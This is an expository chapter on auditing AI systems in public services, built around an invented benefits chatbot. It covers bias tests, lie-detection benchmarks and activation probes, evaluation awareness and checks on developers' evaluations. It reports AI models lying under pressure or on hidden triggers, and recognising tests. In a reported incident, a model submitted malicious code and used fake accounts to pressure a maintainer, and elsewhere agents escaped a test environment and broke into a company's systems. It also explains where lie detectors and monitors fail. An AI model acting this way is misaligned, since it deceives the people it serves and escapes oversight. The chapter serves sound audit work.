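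Another objection is that results depend on how the auditor words and arranges the prompt. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. Rewording the instructions also seemed to reverse the racial gap, but the Black and white names in that sample had come with different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of wording vanished. Auditors can address these problems in fairly ordinary ways, by rotating the order of candidates, giving every group the same applications, and choosing several wordings and formats in advance. Reporting all the results also stops an auditor from choosing a prompt that produces the desired verdict.

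Free text is harder to test because two summaries can differ in many ways without either being worse. To account for random variation, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million résumé summaries and compared how much the text changed when they ran the same name twice with how much it changed when they swapped the name. Swapping the name changed the wording slightly more. The factual sentences stayed largely stable, but the sentence judging the candidate's fit for the job varied with the name, and this made a second model's simulated hiring decisions less consistent. No group consistently fared worse, so an auditor who compared only group averages could have missed the problem, as with model X in the table.

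*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* shows another way to make text comparable. The researchers swapped the sex in 50 real patient notes, asked GPT-4o for possible diagnoses and scored them against the diagnosis at discharge. They ran about 100 prompts for each version of each note, 10,000 in total, so one odd answer could not decide the result. An auditor of the benefits chatbot could list the facts that a correct answer must contain, such as the three-month rule, and count how often each group receives them. This would miss differences in tone, so people would still have to read a sample of the answers.

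### What queries can establish without the training data

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least black-box access. The same training data can produce different models, depending on the training method, settings and chance, so inspecting the data can't establish how a particular model behaves. Auditors can establish this by querying the finished model, at least for the inputs they test. The developer doesn't have to hand over code or data, and auditors can run the same test on every supplier's model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in an experiment that more data and computing power improved measurements of gaps between groups more than deeper access did (see "Testing for deception and what access to a model's internals adds").

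Evidence from queries can do much to establish direct discrimination, because the law doesn't require intent. If the deployed chatbot omits backdating significantly more often for Muslim-sounding names in otherwise identical questions, the auditor has shown, without reading any training documents, that the name affects the service.

When evidence is thin, an audit's result depends on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur use the example of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires an annual bias audit reporting selection rates and ratios between groups, preferably from records of real use. (The section "Observing the deployed service" covers outcomes for real applicants.) The rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify which hypothesis to test. If the auditor presumes a tool is fair until the data show otherwise, the employer benefits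 from supplying as little data as possible. If the employer must show that the gap is below a set limit, it has a reason to supply more. A public body could write the second rule into its contract with a vendor.

Auditors may learn less from their queries if the model recognises that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to say in their own words what a request was for, the models described the obvious comparisons as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, and the disguised ones 2% of the time. The models ranked all the candidates equally in every obvious comparison, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties may therefore not result from the models recognising a test, but an auditor still cannot measure a preference from them.

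Queries alone also can't explain why answers differ, but the agency can help narrow down the cause by letting the auditor repeat the test without the system prompt, and then without the document search. If Clarke and Hussain still get different answers, the likely source is the model itself, and the auditor would need the developer's training records to trace the cause further.

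## Testing for deception and what access to a model's internals adds

An auditor can test for discrimination with queries alone, by comparing what a model tells two people. The auditor can test for deception the same way, by comparing what the model tells a claimant with what it answers when nothing pushes it to mislead. But a lie may also leave traces in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and researchers have recently measured how much an auditor gains from reading them.

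### Telling a lie from an error

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate lies from errors in four steps:

1. Pick a proposition with a checkable answer, such as the number of months for which the agency can backdate a payment.
2. Give the model a reason to say something false about it, and record what it asserts. This is the statement, S.
3. Ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B.
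4. Have a second language model convert each reply into a value for the proposition, and have a program compare S with B. If they differ, the model lied.

"Belief" here means only a consistent answer, so an auditor can use the method without deciding whether models have beliefs as people do. The table shows the method applied to the benefits chatbot, where the correct answer is three months.

| Neutral answers | Answer to the claimant | Result |
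|---|---|---|
| Three months | Three months | Honest and accurate |
| Three months | None | Lie |
| None | None | Honest error |
| None | Three months | Lie by the formula, although the claimant gets the right answer |
| Inconsistent | None | No belief, so the test can't classify the reply |
| Three months | "Please call the helpline" | Evasion, which the test counts separately |

The method covers only explicit falsehoods. If the chatbot explains backdating to Clarke but not to Hussain, it has not lied to either of them under this definition. The auditor would have to catch the omission by counting the facts in each answer.

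*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that MASK puts models under. In the one closest to a public service, the system prompt gives the model the facts privately but encourages it to tell the user something else. An agency could create this pressure unintentionally, for example by giving the chatbot the backdating rule and also telling it to discourage late claims. In such a case, the auditor doesn't need to ask neutral questions because the facts are already in the prompt, but must be able to read the prompt.

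### What honesty tests have found

Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 test items by hand and kept 500 of them private so they could tell if developers had tuned models to the public ones. In early 2025, the models lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of the items. These figures don't estimate how often a claimant would be misled, because the models are now old and the items were designed to push models to lie.

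The more lasting result may be that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A vendor's score for factual accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its model won't lie.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) still flagged recent open models as deceptive on 8% to 27% of MASK items when given no added instruction to deceive. The range is lower than in 2025, but a different team tested different models, so it doesn't establish that models have become more honest.

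Small differences between models mean little because the grading is imperfect. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones on 86.4%. With so few examples, that figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reduced one source of error by asking each pressure question three times and taking the majority answer, so that one stray reply couldn't decide the result. An auditor could easily do the same, and should also have people check a sample of the grades.

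### How a probe reads activations

For every token it processes, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers. A probe turns such a list into a single score. The commonest kind uses logistic regression:

P(lie) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, often averaged over the tokens of the reply, w holds one weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. To train the probe, an auditor collects replies already labelled as honest or lying, runs them through the model, records h at a chosen layer, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels. The model itself doesn't change. The auditor needs the activations from only that layer, but an ordinary customer account doesn't provide them.

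Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. A probe with a high AUROC can still give an auditor many false alarms if lies are rare. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-examined a well-known probe whose creators had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. After they corrected how the code set the threshold, it caught 73.2%. At those rates, if the benefits chatbot sends 100,000 replies and 500 are lies, the probe would flag 366 lies and 995 honest replies, so nearly three in four of its alarms would be false.

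### Whether probes detect lying or something else

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of replies it was trained on, which may be something other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes appeared to work, but the character's system prompt alone was enough to tell which answers were false. When the researchers put true and false answers after the same prompt, some probes did worse than chance.

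In another test, they asked a model questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. This flaw could mislead a public-service audit. If an agency's prompt told its chatbot to discourage late claims, the chatbot would be following its instructions when it falsely said that claims can't be backdated, and such a probe might score that answer as honest.

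The team trained a new probe with added examples in which the system prompt required the wrong answer. On Meta's Llama 3.3, the probe scored at least 0.976 in every test. But the team had built the training data to remove the confusions they were testing for, and they expect that others remain.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests how well detectors identify different kinds of lie. It contains lies and honest replies from four open-weight models in seven settings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one of these settings, in which fine-tuned models answer wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. A public-service model that lied in response to male names would also be discriminating, and an auditor could find this by swapping the names in prompts.

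Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on direct lies and tested them on four of the other settings. The table gives the AUROC of their logistic probe about two-thirds of the way through a Mistral model. The last column is for a probe trained on examples from the same setting and helped by a follow-up question asking whether the last reply was deceptive.

| How the lie arises | Trained on direct lies | Trained on the same setting |
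|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning taught the model the user's gender and to keep it secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The model picks a wrong answer because the context is harmful | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| The model denies knowing something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The activations seem to contain most of the information a detector needs, but the probe has to be trained on the right kind of lie. A probe that scores 0.13 consistently rates honest replies as more deceptive than lies, so it will mislead an auditor who doesn't know that its scores are inverted. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also reports a benefit from matching the probe to the kind of deception. Choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind, with hindsight, raised it by 0.108. An auditor of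 a benefits service would probably do better with a probe trained on false denials of entitlement than with a general lie detector.

### Lies that come from training

A model may lie because a prompt told it to, which is easy to arrange in an experiment, or because of its training. The second case is more worrying for an auditor because the reason doesn't appear in any prompt. It is also harder to study, because a model fine-tuned to deny backdating may no longer represent the three-month rule as true, and its denial would then be an error rather than a lie.

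Cooney and his colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, fine-tuned models to hide information and then checked that the models still used it. One model learned to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. An auditor could use the same method by asking the benefits chatbot to work out the payment on a late claim. If the total includes three months of arrears, the model is using a rule it denies when talking to claimants.

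Detectors that had worked on prompted lies mostly failed on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly labeled honest. Random guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the well-known probe they had corrected, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a new probe that reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?" For a detector that uses only output probabilities, it fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

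A separate language model that read the hidden reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Real reasoning may reveal less, especially if training has penalised it, as happened accidentally in Google's Gemini experiment. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence. An auditor should therefore not certify a model as honest just because a probe found no lies.

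### What more access, data and computing power buy

Companies resist giving auditors activations, so it matters how much activations improve an audit compared with resources that are easier to get. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, which they also call probes, to do three auditing tasks. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and the depth of access. The shallowest access gave only the audited model's output. Deeper levels added its raw scores or probabilities, then its hidden layers one by one, starting with the layer nearest the output.

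For the discrimination task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five input features. The probe had to estimate the gap

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

from between 4 and 100 queries. With all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is defined by the outputs and the main difficulty is the noise in a small sample. When an auditor simply compares two averages, four times as many queries halve that noise.

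In the manipulation task, a developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different input. In the benefits case, the auditor might send Hussain's question while the vendor's software secretly runs Clarke's version and returns that answer, which would hide any discrimination. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. They replaced each input with a similar one that the classifier put in the opposite category with about the same confidence.

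A probe that received only predictions stayed at chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably keeps more information about what the model actually processed because it is closest to the input. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, more data hardly helped.

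For the lie task, the researchers used four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took replies from the part of Liars' Bench in which a system prompt tells the model to be truthful or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

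| | Gaps between groups | Swapped responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More queries or transcripts | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Helps up to about 100 queries | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |
| Deeper access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less |

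The value of access also depended on the model. Using the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, the only model where deeper layers kept improving the results. A regulator that set an access rule after testing Gemma might require too little access to Mistral.

These results apply to lies of the kind the probe was trained on. With all the data and access available, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on those lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. More training transcripts often made detection of unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and so did deeper access for some lies, perhaps because the probe was learning details specific to instructed deception. When models chose wrong answers in a harmful context, detection on Llama and Mistral was close to chance. Some of that failure may come from unreliable labels, which Cooney and colleagues found in the part of Liars' Bench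 that puts models in harmful contexts.

The experiment is a useful start, but it is some way from a real audit. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers and synthetic data, and in the third the models lied because a prompt told them to. The probe may partly have detected traces of that instruction, a similar confusion to the one von Klinski and colleagues found. The charts that compare resources also show the best of 64 runs at each setting, so an auditor with one attempt should expect somewhat worse results. I trust the general pattern more than the exact number of queries that a given level of access can replace.

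### When a model recognises a test

Tests like these are useful only if the model behaves the same in tests as in service. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens that assumption, and an incident in July 2026 illustrated the problem. AISI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

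During that run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake by replaying the episode in a closed environment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or interrupted it with questions, much as MASK compares statements with neutral answers.

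After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with 16 additions, it kept attacking in every sample when the researchers let it continue. Five of the other six models compared also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would do harm. An auditor who asks a chatbot whether it would ever mislead a claimant may therefore get an answer that doesn't reliably predict what it will do.

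Mythos 5's written reasoning was also unreliable. The model often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, and all the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing the attack. Someone who read only the reasoning might have accepted the excuse.

The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about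 the explanation.

A model may behave better than it would in service if it recognises a test of its conduct, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and so expects no real consequences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, which makes its 32% rate of attempted delivery hard to interpret. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 made a similar claim about a real person.

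These were long hacking exercises, and a benefits chatbot that answers short questions may behave differently. But an auditor can take some simple precautions to make tests harder to recognize. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company" because such names make a prompt look like a test. The agency could also let the auditor send test questions through the public website, mixed in with ordinary traffic, and compare the answers with those from a dedicated test account.

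### The dispute over white-box access

AISI's investigators could switch off safeguards and read the models' full reasoning, which many commercial services only summarise. But they lacked the training records they needed to confirm why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument that rigorous audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access. The diminishing returns that Goyal and colleagues measured seem to weaken that argument, since one hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit for detecting familiar lies.

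The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because they consider different uses of access. Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe improves as it reads more layers. Casper and colleagues base much of their case on methods that this experiment did not cover and that require deeper control of the model. These include gradient-based searches for rare failures that a test set would miss, fine-tuning to bring out dormant harmful abilities, and interpretability work.

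Some direct evidence supports deeper access. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. The successful team had both, so the result doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the data. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study in which probes that read a model's activations did only slightly better than detectors that didn't.

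The new results weaken the idea that every audit needs the deepest access available. To test whether the benefits chatbot treats Clarke and Hussain differently, an auditor should usually spend a limited budget on more test cases. To look for lies, it is worth asking for the activations of one late layer and labelled examples of several kinds of lie. Both methods may miss a hidden trigger that makes the chatbot lie to a few claimants, so the case for access to gradients, fine-tuning and the training records is much stronger when that is the concern.

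## Checking the developer's own evaluations

Auditors can save money by reusing tests the developer has already run, since a large developer runs far more than an outsider could afford. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR ran only a handful of tests itself.

A score is hard to use without a record of how the developer produced it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely includes the exact test conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

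### What an auditor needs to rerun a score

| Record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer may have tested a variant that customers never get |
| Prompts | Added instructions, worked examples or search tools can raise the score |
| Sampling settings | These control how randomly the model picks its words and how long it may reason, and both affect the answers |
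| Test items and accepted answers | The questions may be easy or outdated, or may leave out late claims altogether |
| Grader and its error rate | Some of the "correct" answers may be wrong |
| Number of attempts | The developer may have counted the best of several tries |
| Excluded runs | Dropping runs that timed out removes failures if hard questions take longer |
| Tests run but not published | The published results may be the flattering ones |

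The number of attempts a model gets at each question can greatly affect its score. If a model answers correctly with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A chatbot that explains backdating correctly 30% of the time would score 83% on the best of five tries, but a claimant normally gets one answer.

The version a developer evaluates can also differ from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta advertised the rank of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, but had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that customers could download ranked far lower when the site tested it.

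*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need to control sampling and to know whether the developer tested a specially fine-tuned variant. It also calls for stable access, so that evaluators can keep querying the same version after the developer has replaced it. Without this, an auditor who gets a different score can't tell whether the original was wrong or the model has changed. Evaluators also often have little time. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

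If the old version of the model is gone, the auditor can still ask for the full prompts and replies and grade the replies again. This would expose bad grading, but it would not show whether the developer had kept only the best replies.

### How an average hides a failure

Suppose the supplier of the invented benefits chatbot tests an update on 1,000 questions, of which 100 are in Welsh.

| | Questions | Correct before the update | Correct after it |
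|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 95% | 98% |
| Welsh | 100 | 80% | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 93.5% | 94.2% |

A supplier could truthfully announce that an update had improved average accuracy, even if the error rate in Welsh had doubled. The average depends on the mix of questions in the supplier's test. In an office where half the questions are in Welsh, the same update could lower accuracy from 87.5% to 79%. An auditor therefore needs the result for each question, labelled by language and subject, and enough questions in each group to measure its accuracy. With only ten Welsh questions, a fall from eight correct answers to six could easily be chance.

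### Leaked questions, private variants and biased graders

A model may do well on a test because the questions and answers were in its training data. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school maths questions in 2024, matching the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions, but many of the leading models showed little sign of the problem. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more accuracy.

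Writing new questions is a more reliable check than searching the training corpus for the old ones, which may appear there in paraphrase. A model that has memorised a published question and its answer may fail when a claimant words the question differently. For a public service, training on the official page about backdating is not a problem, because the model should give that information.

A developer can also train a model to do well on a test without using any of the test's questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. New questions of the same type might not settle this, so the auditor would also need the post-training records and tests that look quite different from the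 benchmarks.

Developers may also test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study.

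Picking the best of many variants inflates a score even if they are all equally good. Suppose 27 variants would each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and each takes a test of 1,000 questions. The standard error of one score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, so the developer could report roughly 82.5%. Testing the chosen variant again on new questions corrects this. A public body can make the same mistake by trying 27 system prompts and reporting the best score from the test it used to choose among them.

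Automated graders have their own biases. Zheng and colleagues documented several in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). When they asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better and then swapped the order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They also padded answers with a reworded list that added no information. GPT-3.5 wrongly preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. Still, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as the humans agreed with one another. These graders are old, so their exact rates are no guide to current ones, but swapping the order is still an easy check.

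A grader's overall error rate isn't enough if it makes more errors for one group. Let t be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it also accepts. The reported score is

R = s·t + f·(1 − t).

Say the chatbot is right 90% of the time in English and 70% in Polish, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers in both languages. It accepts only 10% of the wrong English answers, but 70% of the wrong Polish ones because it misses subtle mistakes. The reported scores would be 86.5% for English and 87.5% for Polish, which hides a gap of 20 points. If Polish speakers with a knowledge of benefits law grade a random sample by hand, the auditor can estimate s and f for Polish and recover the true figure from

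t = (R − f) / (s − f).

### Audit cards

An outside assessment can also mislead if readers don't know the conditions under which it was done. Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper proposed a standard record of these conditions in *Audit Cards* (2025). A card covers who the auditors were, any conflicts of interest, the scope of their work, their methods, the access and other resources they had, safeguards for the integrity of the process, and how anyone could review the findings.

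The table applies part of this idea to three assessments from 2026. The first is METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1. The second, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examines Anthropic's account of misalignment risk. The third is the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms of that investigation.

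| | Mythos 5.1 | Misalignment review | OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | METR, unpaid | Three METR staff | Three researchers |
| Scope | Ability to do AI research | One section of a risk report | Seven questions agreed in advance |
| Evidence | Developer's scores, a questionnaire, a staff interview and a few tests of METR's own | The internal version of the risk report | Six days of work at OpenAI's offices |
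| Access to the model | Queries, with visible reasoning, for 10 business days | None | No queries to the main model involved |
| Developer's control over the text | Could review and edit; METR signed off | Could redact or veto | Could redact non-public information |

"Independently assessed" would fairly describe all three cases, so a public body learns little from the phrase alone. If a vendor cites an outside assessment of its model, the benefits agency should ask for the terms and check whether the assessors looked at discrimination or deception. None of the three assessments was designed to measure whether a chatbot treats people named Clarke and Hussain alike.

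A card doesn't improve the evidence. It would record that Anthropic supplied the 212 scores, for instance, but METR would still need the underlying replies to check them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, and propose four levels of assurance based on how much an auditor must take on trust. They don't think the top two levels, which require the least trust in the company, are feasible yet.

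### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a self-assessment published in August, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report bases this conclusion on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected across all situations, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from misbehaviour that remains. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limitations. METR (2026) had already raised this in March as its main disagreement with another of the company's risk reports.

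Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section for METR in October, in what they call a "relatively lightweight" review. They did not test the models and worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material withheld from the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording and clarified a few points in response to Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

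METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It put less weight on the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well. That reasoning could fail for the next, more capable model, even if Anthropic's safety measures stayed the same. A benefits auditor might similarly judge that a chatbot does little harm because few people use it, without evidence that its answers are fair.

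METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. It could still agree that the risk was probably low, because evidence can support a best guess without ruling out a serious possibility.

Anthropic's monitoring includes automated checks on how staff and systems use its models. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to judge this monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic. METR itself saw only what Anthropic had put into its own report, and had no raw monitoring logs to compare it with.

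Other parts of the August report also give reason for caution about self-assessment. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months and, after finding it, retrospectively revised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings for the worse.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report about the risk from AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed staff about what its model could do and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. It accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests. An auditor could find the miscounted response only by comparing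 the summary with the individual replies.

Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for November's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and this deeper access led to a more specific disagreement. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This review covered a different section of the August report, so it doesn't prove that more access would have changed the misalignment review.

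Readers of the wider assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on the missing evidence, but they at least know where they are doing so. A public body should insist that its auditors have the same right to disclose redactions.

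### What a public body has to test for itself

Few of the evaluations that developers publish bear directly on public services. BBQ does to some extent. Parrish and colleagues released this set of questions about social stereotypes in 2022, and several developers have used it. A typical item describes two people of different ages or ethnicities and asks which of them did something wrong, when the text doesn't say. The right answer is that it can't be determined. This is relevant to a tool that summarises case files, because the tool should not invent blame. But the stereotypes are American, and a model could get every item right and still omit the backdating rule for Hussain.

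Multilingual tests are often translations of a general exam. OpenAI's translation of MMLU, a widely used exam, covers 14 languages but not Welsh or Polish, and its legal questions are still mostly about American law. MASK, the honesty test described earlier, is closer to a claimant's situation because it pressures models to mislead, but it can't reproduce the pressure in a particular agency's system prompt.

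The most relevant published tests come from researchers and public bodies, such as the study of care notes from a London council or the Home Office's evaluation of its asylum tools. Auditors can copy the designs of these tests, but the scores come from other models, documents and people's cases, so they don't measure how well the audited system performs.

A British benefits agency therefore has to write much of its own test. The questions should follow the rules in force on a stated date in the claimant's part of the country. Scotland, for example, has replaced Personal Independence Payment with its own Adult Disability Payment, so an answer that is correct in Leeds may send a claimant in Glasgow to the wrong agency. Someone who knows the law should write the accepted answers.

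For languages other than English, native speakers should write questions as claimants would ask them, with the usual misspellings and borrowed English terms. Machine translations of the English questions are likely to be tidier than what claimants really write. The agency should report results for each language separately and check the grader in each.

The mix of questions should reflect the real caseload, with extra questions on rare situations where a wrong answer would do a lot of harm, such as a late claim after a bereavement. The agency can then weight the results to estimate accuracy for the whole service. Even if the chatbot makes no errors on n randomly chosen questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 300 questions, that limit is 1%, or up to 1,000 wrong answers in every 100,000.

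The agency should keep some of the questions secret from the vendor, run the test on the complete service, and repeat it whenever the model, system prompt, document collection or law changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. An agency could write this into its contract so that a vendor who updates the model can't keep quoting the old score.

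## Observing the deployed service

Records of the live service, unlike test results, contain the questions people asked, the answers they got and what happened to those people afterwards. An auditor can also use these records to check whether the service still runs the model that passed the test.

### How a service comes to differ from the tested model

Suppose the invented benefits chatbot explained backdating correctly in every test in March, but in June it tells Fatima Hussain that backdating isn't possible. The agency might have edited the system prompt to make replies shorter, or a web team might have replaced the official page on late claims. The vendor might have added a filter that removes anything resembling financial advice. Any of these could have changed the answer without a change to the model's weights.

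Suppliers also change their services without telling customers, sometimes by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) gives examples from 2025. In three incidents, a rogue employee or a bad update altered the system prompt of the version of Grok on the social network X. Infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

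Where officials check the model's drafts, how carefully they check matters as much as the model. A poor model is fairly harmless if officials correct every wrong draft, but not if they accept every draft. If they correct drafts more carefully for people who write fluent English, the service treats people unequally even when the drafts are equally good for everyone.

### The log an auditor needs

To find out why Hussain got the wrong answer, an auditor needs a log entry for each exchange with at least these fields:

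| Field | What to record | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time and case | Date, time and a coded case number | Whether similar cases got different treatment in the same week |
| Version | Exact model, system prompt, document collection and filters in force | Which change came just before a rise in wrong answers |
| Prompt | The user's words and anything the software added | Whether identical questions got different answers |
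| Retrieved text | The passages that the search returned, with their dates | Whether a false denial came from an outdated page |
| Output | The reply before and after filtering, with any written reasoning | Whether the model or a filter removed the rule, and whether the reply contradicts the reasoning |
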